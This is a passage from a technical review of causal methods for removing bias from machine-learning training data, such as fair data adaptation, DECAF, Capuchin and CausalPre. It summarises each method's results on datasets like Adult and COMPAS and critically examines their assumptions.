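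Removing the cause here means correcting the labels only until the remaining effect is within the threshold. The repaired Adult data retain an indirect effect of 4.9 points, when 5 are allowed. Correcting labels makes sense if they are the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, but the labels in Adult are incomes from a census, so some repaired records show incomes that people did not earn.

### Moving people to the same rank in another group

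Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, change features as well as outcomes. Their method goes through the variables that the protected attribute influences, in causal order, and replaces each person's value with the value at the same rank, or quantile, in a baseline group.

One of their examples is a loan applicant whose sex affects her education and salary. With men as the baseline and invented numbers, the method would treat her as follows.

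1. She has 14 years of education, more than 60% of women have. The man who is ahead of 60% of men has 15 years, so her adapted education is 15.
2. She earns $40,000, more than 70% of women with 14 years of education. Among men with 15 years, the salary at that rank is $52,000, which becomes her adapted salary.
3. If she is in the training data, her outcome may change too. Suppose she defaulted, as do 30% of women with her original values, but only 20% of men with her adapted ones. The method keeps the default with probability 20/30 and otherwise records a repayment.

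The second step compares her with men who have her adapted education, so a correction to one variable carries over to the variables it influences. The men's records stay as they are. The lender trains a classifier on the adapted records. It also adapts each new applicant's record before scoring, which requires knowing the applicant's sex. *fairadapt* (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024) describes a software package that carries out these steps.

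Admissible attributes keep their original values. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that an attribute can be admissible in one setting and not in another. Physical strength might be admissible when a company hires for heavy manual work, but not when a college recruits students for an athletics course.

The method adapts outcomes as well as attributes because a classifier trained on the original outcomes can use an admissible attribute as a proxy for the protected one. Suppose sex affects both salary and hobbies, only salary affects repayment, and the developer declares hobbies admissible. If the developer adapts the salaries but keeps the original repayment labels, the labels still contain the effect of sex. A classifier will then give weight to hobbies, which have no influence on repayment, because they are the only remaining clue to an applicant's sex.

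The claim that this woman would have earned $52,000 as a man depends on the assumption that she would have kept her rank. Plečko and Meinshausen concede that no experiment could test this, even in principle. If the assumption is false, the claim about the individual fails, but the adapted features still have the same distribution in both groups, so any classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity as long as no attribute is admissible.

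Ranks are also ambiguous when a variable has only a few values. If 50% of men and 40% of women have a degree, the method has to give degrees to one in six of the women without one, chosen at random.

The choice of baseline also affects the adapted data and the predictions. With white defendants as the baseline in the COMPAS data, adaptation lowered the number of earlier offences recorded for five non-white men aged 30, from 20 to 11 for one man and from 4 to 3 for another. With non-white defendants as the baseline, a classifier would predict more reoffending overall. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest averaging the predictions from both baselines to address this.

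In their tests, no other method beat theirs on both accuracy and the gap between groups in Adult, and only reweighing did slightly better in COMPAS. But they first had to make Adult fit their graph, which has no link between sex and age or race. The sample does have such links, so they kept only the white people and dropped men at random until the men's ages matched the women's, which left 26,052 of 48,842 records.

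A stricter test is to compare the adapted data with data from a world known to be fair, which is possible only in simulation. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) generated 25 pairs of credit datasets from a known graph. In one dataset of each pair, the protected attribute affected the features and the outcome, and in the other it affected neither. Classifiers trained on the unfair data had an average gap of 17.5 points between groups, compared with 1.3 points in the fair world. Adaptation reduced the gap to 1.8 points, as did residual-based warping, a related method that estimates ranks with simpler models.

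Leininger and colleagues then tested adaptation on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the applications from white applicants and 48.6% of those from Black applicants. Adaptation cut the gap in predictions from 19.1 percentage points to 1.1. The AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, hardly changed (0.716 before and 0.712 after). This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the second AUC measures agreement with adapted approvals, and nobody knows whom these lenders would have approved in a fair world. The graph also included only a handful of the more than 100 variables on file.

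In this method, removing the cause means subtracting the estimated effect of the protected attribute from each record. The woman in the example still has to repay the loan out of $40,000. If low pay makes repayment harder, her adapted record overstates what she can afford.

### Generating new records with some arrows cut

In 2021, van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues proposed *DECAF*, which replaces the original records entirely with artificial ones. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial records, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. In DECAF, the Producing network is made up of a separate small network for each variable, which takes the variable's direct causes in the graph and random noise as inputs.

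Once trained, the networks run in the order of the graph. For the lender, the first generates a race, the next two use it to generate a zip code and an income, and the last uses all three to generate a decision. The developer can remove the arrow from race to the decision by giving the last network a substitute value for race, either fixed or randomly drawn. The record still shows the race that the first network generated. Removing different arrows requires no new training, so the developer can use one trained system to generate datasets for several definitions of fairness.

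Which arrows to cut depends on the definition of fairness. The last column shows the rules applied to the lender's graph. In the final row, income is the admissible attribute.

| Definition | Arrows to cut | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness: the classifier does not use the protected attribute directly | The arrow between the protected attribute and the outcome. If both point to a third variable, also one of those two arrows | Race → decision |
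| Demographic parity | Every arrow between the outcome and a variable that is associated with the protected attribute | Race → decision, zip code → decision, income → decision |
| Conditional fairness: equal rates among people with the same admissible attributes | Every arrow between the outcome and a variable that is still associated with the protected attribute once the admissible attributes are held fixed | Race → decision, zip code → decision |

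The cut has to stop the classifier from learning to rely on zip code at all. Van Breugel and colleagues explain that cutting the arrow from race to zip code, where segregation enters, would fail because a classifier trained on such data would still learn to use zip codes, and the real applicants it later assessed would still live in segregated areas.

"DECAF: Generating Fair Synthetic Data Using Causally-Aware Generative Networks" tests DECAF on the Adult dataset with the graph that Zhang and colleagues had inferred. It reports two gaps in the predictions of a neural network trained on each synthetic dataset. The direct gap is how much the predictions change when only the recorded sex is changed, and the total gap is the difference between predictions for men and for women. FairGAN is an earlier generator of fair data that does not use a causal graph.

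| Synthetic data | AUC | Direct gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, no arrows cut | 0.78 | 15.2 points | 19.8 points |
| DECAF, fairness through unawareness | 0.77 | 0.4 points | 5.4 points |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.77 | 0.3 points | 3.9 points |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.67 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| FairGAN | 0.77 | 0.9 points | 9.7 points |

Demographic parity substantially reduced accuracy because it removes the influence of every cause of income that is associated with sex. Fair data adaptation has the same goal but preserves each woman's rank among women, so a classifier can still distinguish well-paid women from badly paid ones.

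The result for fairness through unawareness suggests a different main cause of the gap from the one Zhang and colleagues found using the same graph. They had estimated a direct effect of 2.5 points, with most of the influence of sex running through marital status. Cutting the direct link should then have left most of the gap, but it removed about 14 of the 20 points. The two-valued attributes in the earlier study may have hidden some of the direct effect, or DECAF's networks may have exaggerated it.

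In a second experiment, van Breugel and colleagues added a known bias to data on credit approvals by denying credit to members of one ethnic group with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. DECAF removed the added bias about as well as FairGAN did, and its synthetic records resembled the original data more closely. The test was favourable to DECAF because the added bias ran along a single arrow into the outcome.

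DECAF cannot enforce equalized odds, because that criterion depends on the errors of a classifier trained later. It removes the cause of bias only in the sense that the outcome in its synthetic records no longer depends on certain variables. Race and income are still linked in those records, as they are among real applicants.

### Letting a person edit the graph

The methods so far take the graph and the list of unfair paths as given. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) is a visual tool in which the user supplies both. The tool draws a first graph with the PC algorithm and estimates the strength of each arrow with a linear model. The user corrects the arrows, and the tool shows whether each correction improves the fit to the data. The user then deletes or weakens the arrows that seem unfair.

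After each change, the tool regenerates the variable that the arrow points to, along with everything downstream of it, and copies the other columns unchanged. In the regenerated variable, a cause x with strength β contributes

αβx + (1 − α)βr

where r is a random value with roughly the same distribution as x. With α = 1 the arrow is intact, with α = 0.65 the user has weakened it by 35%, and with α = 0 the person's real value has no influence. The tool then rescales the new column to restore its original distribution. If 25% of people had high incomes before, about 25% still do, but they may be different people.

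Ghai and Mueller demonstrate the tool on 3,000 records from Adult. The PC algorithm had drawn an arrow from marital status to gender, which they reversed. They then deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, to type of employer and to weekly hours. In the resulting data, the share of women with high incomes rose from 12% to 21%, and the gap between men and women fell from 19 points to 6. A classifier trained on the new data was 75% accurate, compared with 82% for one trained on the original data without the gender column.

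On COMPAS, the classifier's false positive and false negative rates became nearly equal across races, but the racial gap in recorded reoffending narrowed only from 12.1 to 11.1 points. Ghai and Mueller suggest that gaps can remain because the data lack some proxies or because linear models are too simple.

More seriously, the arrows that Ghai and Mueller deleted in the Adult dataset run from gender to its effects, which is the kind of cut van Breugel and colleagues warn against. A classifier trained on the new data can still use marital status and working hours to predict income, and both still differ by sex among real people. Ghai and Mueller's tests appear to use the original records only for the outcomes that accuracy is checked against, so they do not show whether the smaller gaps would last when the classifier is applied to real people.

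Ghai and Mueller also ran a study with ten volunteers, eight graduate students and two software engineers, most with a background in computer science. Each volunteer used D-BIAS and a mock automatic tool that produced equally good results at the press of a button. After a short tutorial, all ten completed five set tasks with D-BIAS, including finding proxies and repairing the Adult data. They rated D-BIAS higher than the automatic tool for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. All these differences were statistically significant.

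The study did not examine whether different people would delete the same arrows. This matters because the user decides what counts as a cause. Ghai and Mueller deleted the arrow from gender to marital status because they thought it reflected a skewed sample, in which most of the men were married and most of the women single. Zhang and colleagues had treated marital status in the same dataset as a route for discrimination. Two of the volunteers worried about biased users, and the tool can increase bias. When Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of two arrows, the share of women with high incomes fell to 1% while the share of men rose to 38%. The tool logs every change, so an organisation can at least find out who made it.

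### Choosing what to change in the world

None of these repairs changes society itself. In *A Causal Linear Model to Quantify Edge Flow and Edge Unfairness*, Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran (2020) proposed using the graph to decide which real-world source of unfairness an agency with a limited budget should tackle first. They extended the idea to nonlinear relationships in *A Causal Approach for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal* (2021).

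Their example is a court that grants or refuses bail. In the graph, race and gender influence literacy, employment and the decision itself, partly through one another. If the arrow from race to literacy matters most, the remedy might be scholarships, but these would not address bias that comes mainly from the arrow from race to the decision.

The method gives each arrow out of a protected attribute two numbers. The first, edge unfairness, is the average change in the probability of the variable at the arrow's head when the influence along that arrow is set to zero, divided by the size of the influence. The second, potential, describes how much the total effect of the protected attributes on bail could fall if the edge unfairness were reduced. The arrow's priority is

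priority = w₁ × edge unfairness + w₂ × potential

with weights that the agency chooses.

Potential is hard to calculate because the total effect cannot be written in terms of edge unfairness without a linear model. Ravishankar and colleagues instead use edge unfairness to write an upper limit on the total effect, and define potential by how quickly that limit falls. They prove that if every arrow's edge unfairness is zero, the limit is zero, and so is the total effect.

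Lowering the limit does not guarantee a smaller total effect. Tests of the relationship used simulated versions of the bail graph, with no real court data. The limit and the total effect fell together when the other arrows carried little unfairness, but this pattern weakened when another arrow, such as the one from race to employment, carried a lot. The ranking is therefore least reliable when unfairness has several large sources, which is also when an agency would most need it.

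This is the only one of these methods in which removing the cause can mean changing the conditions that produced the data. But it only ranks arrows and does not estimate what scholarships would cost or how far they would weaken the link between race and literacy. A lower-priority arrow may be much cheaper to change. Scholarships would also take years to affect who comes before a bail judge. For existing data, Ravishankar and colleagues offer a separate repair that reduces the unfairness of all the arrows together while keeping the distribution close to the original.

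## Changing training data when the full causal graph is unknown

Most developers do not have a complete causal graph. A lender may not know whether education affects where people live or the other way round, but still be sure that zip code should not influence loan decisions. Several data repair methods require only this kind of judgment, and others require only that the developer identify the protected attribute.

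### Fairness defined by a list of admissible attributes

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) give the exact definition of justifiable fairness, which depends on the user's list of admissible attributes, in *Interventional Fairness*, the conference version of the *Capuchin* paper. Let S be the protected attribute, O the classifier's decision, and K any set of other attributes that includes all the admissible ones. A classifier is justifiably fair if, for every such K and every value k,

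P(O | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(O | do(S = 1), do(K = k))

Under this definition, if an intervention fixes the admissible attributes, changing the protected attribute must not change the chance of a favourable decision, no matter which other attributes the intervention also fixes. A classifier meets the definition if every directed path from the protected attribute to the decision passes through an admissible attribute.

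The definition uses interventions because simply comparing rates can mislead. Salimi and colleagues describe a hypothetical college that admits all qualified applicants and nobody else. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified.

| | Admitted to department A | Admitted to department B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 of 10 | 40 of 90 |
| Women | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Both departments admit a larger share of men, but only because of who applied where. The few men who chose department A were all qualified, and most of the unqualified women chose department B. If everyone had to apply to department A, half of each sex would get in. The college is therefore justifiably fair when department is the only admissible attribute.

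The definition protects groups, not individuals. Suppose an admissions office accepts men who have a hidden trait and women who lack it, and half of each sex has the trait. The office then accepts half of the men and half of the women, so it satisfies the definition, even though changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. The office would violate the definition only if the data recorded the trait.

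### A condition that developers can check in the data

Developers cannot calculate the effects of interventions without a causal graph, but Salimi and colleagues prove that a condition on the training data is sufficient for fairness. The condition is that, among people with the same admissible attributes, the label is statistically independent of the protected attribute and all inadmissible attributes. If income is a lender's only admissible attribute, applicants with equal incomes must have equal approval rates regardless of race or zip code.

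Any "reasonable" classifier trained on such data is justifiably fair. A classifier is reasonable if its predictions approximately match the rates in its training data:

P(O = 1 | X = x) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X = x)

where X stands for the inputs and Y for the label. This is a strong assumption, since a classifier with the error bias described earlier violates it. The guarantee also extends to new applicants only if the repair leaves unchanged how race and zip code vary among people with the same income.

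The condition is stricter than the definition. The hypothetical college is fair but fails the condition, because admission within each department depends on qualifications, which are not on the list of legitimate attributes. A repair would make admission unrelated to qualifications. Users therefore have to list every legitimate attribute, including those that have nothing to do with sex.

Training only on the admissible attributes also guarantees fairness for a reasonable classifier. Salimi and colleagues object that dropping even one inadmissible column can reduce accuracy, and that the approach does not help an organisation that must release its full dataset.

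### How Capuchin repairs the records

Capuchin, their system, inserts and deletes records until the condition holds. It first turns the condition into a multivalued dependency, a type of constraint that database researchers already knew how to handle. For the lender, this means that if two records have the same income, the data must also contain a record with that income, the area of the first and the decision of the second.

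This constraint does not depend on how often a record occurs, so Capuchin numbers the copies of each record and treats the copy number as part of the area. The eight records below follow an example from the paper, with invented meanings, and area is inadmissible.

| Record | Income | Area | Decision | Copy | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | A | Refused | 1 | Kept |
| 2 | Low | A | Refused | 2 | Kept |
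| 3 | Low | A | Refused | 3 | Deleted |
| 4 | Low | A | Approved | 1 | Kept |
| 5 | Low | A | Approved | 2 | Kept |
| 6 | Low | B | Refused | 1 | Kept |
| 7 | Low | B | Refused | 2 | Deleted |
| 8 | High | B | Approved | 1 | Kept |
| New | Low | B | Approved | 1 | Inserted |

Before the repair, the lender approved two of the five low-income applicants in area A and neither of the two in area B. Afterwards, the approval rate was 50% in both areas. Without copy numbers, inserting only the new record would have satisfied the constraint, but the rates would have been 40% in area A and 33% in area B.

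Capuchin can search for the smallest repair with a MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the best way to satisfy a set of logical rules. Each possible record becomes a variable that is true if the record is in the repaired data. Hard rules express the constraint, and the solver must satisfy all of them. There is also a soft rule for keeping each original record and for leaving out each new one, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can.

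The repair in the table breaks three soft rules. Deleting records 4 and 5 breaks only two, so a solver would choose that instead, and every low-income applicant would then be refused. Capuchin minimises the number of changes, regardless of whether they help the worse-treated group or harm the better-treated one.

The other approach is matrix factorisation. For each income, Capuchin counts the records by area and decision. Among low-income applicants, area A has 3 refusals and 2 approvals, and area B has 2 refusals and no approvals. Decisions are independent of area exactly when one row of counts is a multiple of the other, so Capuchin looks for the closest table with that property. The simplest version, independent coupling, calculates the new table from the row and column totals. Since 2 of the 7 low-income applicants received loans, both areas get an approval rate of 2/7, or about 29%.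 The guarantee for new applicants requires the mix of areas at each income to stay the same, which independent coupling achieves exactly and the other versions only approximately.

No known algorithm finds the smallest repair quickly in every case. In practice, Capuchin took 12 to 40 seconds on the 48,000 records in Adult and 2 to 8 seconds on the 7,000 records in COMPAS, depending on the version.

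### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Salimi and colleagues measured discrimination with an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a favourable decision among people with the same admissible attributes. A ratio of 1 means no measured discrimination. They repaired only the training data and tested the classifiers on original records.

The Capuchin study treated working hours, occupation, age and education in the Adult dataset as admissible and marital status as inadmissible, partly because Adult reports household income for married people and more of the men in it are married. A partial repair with MaxSAT removed almost 50% of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by about 1%. All versions of Capuchin reduced discrimination in all three types of classifier tested. The remaining bias was mostly not statistically significant and generally favoured women.

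Capuchin's classifiers were also much more accurate than classifiers trained without the protected and inadmissible columns. Salimi and colleagues explain that this was because they enforced the condition only approximately. If it held exactly, race or marital status would add no information about the label beyond what the admissible attributes provide, and using them would not make a classifier more accurate. Much of the accuracy Capuchin preserves must therefore come from influence it has not removed.

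For COMPAS, the admissible attributes were age, prior convictions and charge severity, so the repair addressed only the direct influence of race. All versions again reduced discrimination, but matrix factorisation and independent coupling did better than MaxSAT, whose set of rules becomes very large when there are few admissible attributes. On a simplified version of COMPAS, two older methods for reducing the overall gap between races increased discrimination among defendants with the same admissible attributes, although some of the increases were not statistically significant.

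### Who decides what is admissible

Researchers have classified the COMPAS column for recorded earlier offences differently. Capuchin left it unchanged, while the fair data adaptation of Plečko and Meinshausen reduced its values for non-white men. If police had arrested non-white people more readily for the same conduct, Capuchin's repair would preserve that bias.

The measure of discrimination cannot reveal a bad choice of admissible variables, because it depends on the same list. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants in area A and 50% in area B, whatever their race, and that 70% of white applicants but only 30% of Black applicants live in area A. It then approves 71% of white and 59% of Black applicants. The odds ratio is 1.7 if area is inadmissible and exactly 1 if area is admissible, even though the classifier and the applicants are the same. A lender could therefore pass the test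 by adding area to the list.

This objection also applies to methods that use a full graph, since their users must decide which paths are unfair. A list at least puts the judgment in writing, where a court or regulator can dispute it, as the US Supreme Court did with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. But whether a classifier counts as "justifiably fair" always depends on the list someone chose.

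### Estimating a fair world from small groups of attributes

A repair can satisfy the condition and still produce implausible data. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, give the example of an employer that hires for manual labour and prefers men regardless of strength. Strength is an admissible basis for hiring. A method that only enforces independence might change the records until all the men are strong and all the women are weak. Sex then no longer affects hiring among equally strong people, but the data misrepresent women's strength.

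CausalPre instead estimates how the data would look in a hypothetical fair world and generates new records from that distribution. It aims for

P_fair = P(all attributes except the label) × P(label | admissible and additional attributes)

Additional attributes are those unrelated to the protected attribute, such as qualifications in the hypothetical college. The first factor preserves the relationships among the attributes, including the link between sex and strength. The second factor makes the label depend only on legitimate attributes. Without additional attributes, this is the same distribution that Capuchin's independent coupling is designed to produce, so the main advance is estimating it for data with many columns.

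Counting every combination is impossible in a large dataset, since 20 attributes with 10 values each have 10²⁰ combinations. CausalPre therefore divides the attributes into small overlapping groups. For six attributes, the estimate might be

P(V₁, V₂) × P(V₃, V₄ | V₁) × P(V₅, V₆ | V₄)

To choose the groups, CausalPre calculates how much information each attribute gives about every other attribute. It starts the groups from weakly related attributes, adds each remaining attribute to the group it is most strongly linked to, and then lets the groups overlap. It generates the new records one group at a time and draws the label last, based on the legitimate attributes most strongly associated with it.

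On Census-KDD, an income dataset with about 196,000 records and 28 attributes, CausalPre reduced discrimination by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network. AUC fell by less than 0.7%. The repair took less than two minutes, while Capuchin's MaxSAT version did not finish in eight hours. On simulated data with 60 million records, Capuchin's matrix factorisation ran out of memory at 20 attributes, while CausalPre handled 70. In another simulation with a known graph, CausalPre was the only method tested that removed all unfair relationships and kept all fair ones.

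Zheng and colleagues counted a repair as invalid if it left more discrimination than the original data had, or if its AUC was lower than that of a classifier trained without the protected and inadmissible columns. Capuchin often failed this test, even though it had beaten the simpler approach in its own paper. This may be because Zheng and colleagues had to adapt it to handle additional attributes, or because its original tests used partial repairs.

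The second part of their test is also a doubtful standard, because they calculated AUC from the original outcomes, which include the discrimination. A complete repair makes the inadmissible columns useless for prediction, so its AUC should only match the AUC from dropping them, apart from chance differences in training. A method that does clearly better may still be using some of the influence it was meant to remove. On Census-KDD, CausalPre left between 23% and 41% of the measured discrimination in place.

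### Ambiguous and missing attributes

In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, the same researchers (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) address attributes that do not clearly belong on either list. They note that even experts in a field can struggle to decide whether an attribute is admissible. Their method, LatentPre, adds a hidden attribute to represent legitimate information that the data contain only indirectly.

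One of their examples is a lender that must decide how to treat zip code. Zip code is related to race through segregation, but it may also contain information about local economic conditions. If a town depends on one large factory that is about to close, its residents' finances are less secure than their current wealth suggests. Declaring zip code inadmissible would discard this information, so LatentPre is designed to represent the economic risk separately.

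In the other example, a university awards scholarships to students who are likely to succeed. Socioeconomic status is protected, and test scores are inadmissible because richer students can pay for preparation and repeated attempts. A high score from a poor student may be evidence of resilience, which predicts success but isn't recorded in the data. LatentPre is designed to infer resilience from the scores.

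The method works as follows.

1. It finds the inadmissible attributes that remain associated with the label when up to two other attributes are held fixed.
2. It divides them into two groups that are as weakly related as possible and removes the direct links between the groups.
3. It adds a hidden attribute that influences both groups and the label but is independent of the protected attribute.
4. It alternates between estimating the hidden attribute's value for each record and updating the model, until the fit stops improving.
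5. It generates new records from the model and deletes the hidden column.

The split in the second step is necessary because the method must infer the hidden attribute from its effects. The two groups and the label provide three separate clues. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these almost always determine the hidden attribute's influence uniquely.

The experiments simulated ambiguity by moving randomly chosen useful attributes to the inadmissible list, and missing information by deleting such attributes. They changed one attribute each in Adult and COMPAS, and six in Census-KDD.

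| Dataset | Discrimination removed, ambiguous attributes | AUC lost | Discrimination removed, missing attributes | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

The hidden attribute seems to recover useful information. On Adult, it improved the AUC by about 15% with an ambiguous attribute and 4% with a missing one, compared with a version without it. LatentPre is slower than CausalPre. Its longest run took 2,573 seconds (about 43 minutes), while CausalPre finished some of these tasks in under 2 seconds.

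These tests do not show whether the recovered information is legitimate. Zheng and colleagues moved attributes they had already classified as acceptable, whereas a real lender would not know which part of zip code's influence is acceptable. LatentPre assumes that the acceptable part is unrelated to race. If most of the factory's workers are Black, the risk of its closure is related to race, and the hidden attribute can represent only the part of that risk that is unrelated to race.

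The scholarship example also conflicts with the original definition of justifiable fairness. A score reflects both status and resilience, so a classifier has to use a student's status to infer resilience from the score. Of two students with equal scores, it would favour the poorer one, which may be what a scholarship committee wants. The definition forbids this because changing a student's status would change the decision even when an intervention fixes the score. A direct effect compensates for an indirect one, as in the lending score that deducts points from men to offset their higher incomes. The odds ratio in these tests does not detect the direct effect because it holds only admissible attributes fixed.

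### Methods that need no list

*FITNESS* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires only the protected attribute and the label. Its causal graph has three nodes: these two and "hidden factors", which include every other attribute. The method changes both the protected attribute and the label in some training records. For example, it might turn a low-earning man into a high-earning woman and leave the rest of the record unchanged. A search algorithm sets the number of records to change by balancing two measures of predictive performance against two measures based on true and false positive rates.

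FITNESS improved fairness in every combination of task and classifier that Xiao and colleagues tested, and reduced predictive performance in 26.67% of them. With a random forest on the Adult dataset, the difference in true positive rates between men and women fell from 8 points to 0, and accuracy stayed at 84%. The gap in favourable predictions fell only from 19 points to 12, which is unsurprising because the search did not target demographic parity. It did not target any causal effect either. Because its graph combines all other attributes into one node, FITNESS cannot be used to separate influence through education from influence through marital status.

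In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to make fair predictions without being given a causal graph. They generated about 1.5 million artificial causal models, each with a protected attribute. From each model they produced a biased dataset and the outcomes that would have occurred without the arrows out of the protected attribute. The network learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. A developer can then give it a real dataset, name the protected attribute and receive predictions without further training.

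Under the causal graphs that Robertson and colleagues assumed for Adult and a law school admissions dataset, changing the protected attribute altered FairPFN's average prediction by less than 1 percentage point. In simulations, where the true effect was known, errors reached 20 points, mainly in datasets with fewer than 250 records. FairPFN handles only one protected attribute, which must have two values and no causes of its own. If the attribute does have causes, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race but made its predictions more strongly related to sex.

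FairPFN avoids the dispute over the list by treating every path as inadmissible and removing the protected attribute's entire effect. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the law is often more permissive. American law allows some indirect effects for business necessity, such as when a research company hires people with doctorates. EU law has a similar exception but requires proportionality, so an indirect effect may be no larger than necessary. Justifiable fairness cannot express that limit either, because it lets an admissible attribute carry any amount of influence.

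## Using a causal diagnosis to choose how to retrain

A developer whose classifier has failed a fairness audit has to choose between pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and the wrong choice can widen the gap between groups. In *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, Zhang and Sun (2022) proposed using a causal analysis of the biased model to choose.

### A trial of nine corrections

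Zhang and Sun first tested how well standard corrections work. They trained a neural network on each of four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit (which classes bank customers as good or bad credit risks) and Bank Marketing (which records whether clients opened a term deposit). They measured bias by sex, race or age, separately and in pairs, which gave ten combinations of model and protected attribute. They applied two pre-processing, four in-processing and three post-processing methods to each combination.

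The gap in favourable predictions between groups grew in 18 of these 90 cases. Most of the 18 involved in-processing or post-processing. A correction could also help with one attribute but do harm with another. For example, a method that changes some decisions at random to achieve equalized odds narrowed the gap between men and women in Adult by around 4% but widened the gap between races by 20%.

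The method that narrowed the gap most differed by dataset. It was in-processing for Adult, reweighing for German Credit and Bank Marketing, and reject option classification for COMPAS. Reject option classification is a post-processing method that, where the model is least certain, gives the favourable decision to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to everyone else. It closed most of the gap in COMPAS but lowered accuracy by more than 30%, from a starting level of 72.7%.

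Reweighing narrowed the gap in all ten combinations with little loss of accuracy. But in eight of them it increased individual discrimination, which Zhang and Sun measure as the share of people whose prediction changes when only their protected attribute changes. The lender's data show how this can happen. Suppose sex affects repayment only through income, and at a certain income half of the men and half of the women repay. With the weights calculated earlier (1.25 for women who repaid, 0.83 for women who defaulted, and the reverse for men), repayments make up 60% of the weighted records for women at that income and 40% for men. A network trained on the weighted data becomes more accurate by using sex directly, which would not have helped before reweighing. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) makes the general point that balancing a dataset is not equivalent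 to removing an arrow from its causal graph.

### The selection rule

Zhang and Sun treat the trained network as a causal graph. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, simple units that each calculate a number from the numbers in the previous layer. The arrows run from the inputs through these layers to the prediction. Unlike with a causal graph of society, a developer knows every arrow in this graph and can carry out any intervention exactly.

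The rule works as follows.

1. Measure the gap in the network's predictions. This is the baseline.
2. Set one input, such as working hours, to the same value for everyone and measure the gap again. Repeat this for every value the input can take, and average the results.
3. Do the same for each hidden neuron, using evenly spaced values between its lowest and highest output.
4. Count an input or neuron as responsible if its average is above the baseline.
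5. If no more than 10% of the inputs and no more than 10% of the neurons are responsible, choose post-processing.
6. Otherwise, calculate the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, for the averages of the responsible inputs and for those of the responsible neurons. If it is larger for the inputs, choose pre-processing. If not, choose in-processing.

The last step assumes that a correction needs a target. Changing the data might help if a few inputs stand out from the rest, and changing the training procedure might help if a few neurons do.

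For sex in the Adult dataset, the baseline gap was 24.9 percentage points. Three of the 12 inputs (25%) and 33 of the 124 hidden neurons (26.6%) had averages above this gap, which ruled out post-processing. The coefficient of variation was higher for the neurons (0.152) than for the inputs (0.041), so the rule selected in-processing. The best in-processing method removed 24.8 of the 24.9 points.

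### How often the rule was right

The next table shows the result for each combination, along with the type of correction that narrowed the gap most. (One sentence in the paper gives pre-processing as the choice for Adult, but the authors' own table and worked example both give in-processing.)

| Dataset and attribute | Variation, inputs | Variation, neurons | Rule's choice | Narrowed the gap most |
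|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.041 | 0.152 | In-processing | In-processing |
| Adult, race | 0.104 | 0.215 | In-processing | In-processing |
| Adult, sex and race | 0.095 | 0.163 | In-processing | In-processing |
| German Credit, sex | 0.339 | 0.323 | Pre-processing | Pre-processing |
| German Credit, age | 0.160 | 0.096 | Pre-processing | Pre-processing |
| German Credit, sex and age | 0.269 | 0.235 | Pre-processing | Pre-processing |
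| Bank Marketing, age | 0.183 | 0.142 | Pre-processing | Pre-processing |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.052 | 0.045 | Pre-processing | Post-processing |
| COMPAS, race | 0.056 | 0.034 | Pre-processing | Post-processing |
| COMPAS, sex and race | 0.0018 | 0.002 | In-processing | Post-processing |

The rule picked the best type of correction in 7 of 10 cases. It picked the best type in all 10 when Zhang and Sun scored each correction by its improvement in fairness minus its loss of accuracy. That score gives equal weight to a one-point loss of accuracy and a one-point reduction in the fairness gap, and a different weighting could change which correction scores best.

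This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and Sun designed the rule after seeing how the corrections performed on these ten combinations, then evaluated it on the same ten. They checked that the choice for Adult held up across ten random splits of the data and on slightly altered records, but they didn't test the rule on a new dataset. The ten cases also aren't independent. The seven successes on the gap alone come from three datasets, and the right answer is the same for every case within a dataset. Choosing between pre-processing and in-processing with one coin toss per dataset would therefore get all seven right one time in eight.

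The rule did worse when Zhang and Sun repeated the analysis with individual discrimination in place of the gap. It selected in-processing in eight cases, which was right after they took accuracy into account, and reweighing in two, which was wrong. A developer who ignored the diagnosis and always chose in-processing would have done better.

The rule selects post-processing only when a network has few responsible inputs and neurons. No network met that condition, so that branch remains untested. The rule also selects only a type of correction. If it selects in-processing, the developer still has to try the available in-processing methods and keep the best, which uses up part of the time the diagnosis was supposed to save. The diagnosis itself takes less than ten minutes per combination.

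### What the rule counts as responsible

The fourth step is hard to justify. Freezing a variable stops it from passing on differences between groups, so a variable that produces the gap should have an average below the baseline. Suppose a lender's classifier decides on income alone and approves more men because men earn more. Freezing income gives everyone the same decision, so the gap falls to zero. Income causes the whole gap, yet it would not count as responsible under the rule. The rule instead selects variables whose normal variation was keeping the gap down, or whose frozen values bring many people close to the decision threshold, where small differences in score matter most. The averages may still be useful for understanding a network, but they do not measure how much each part contributes to its unfairness.

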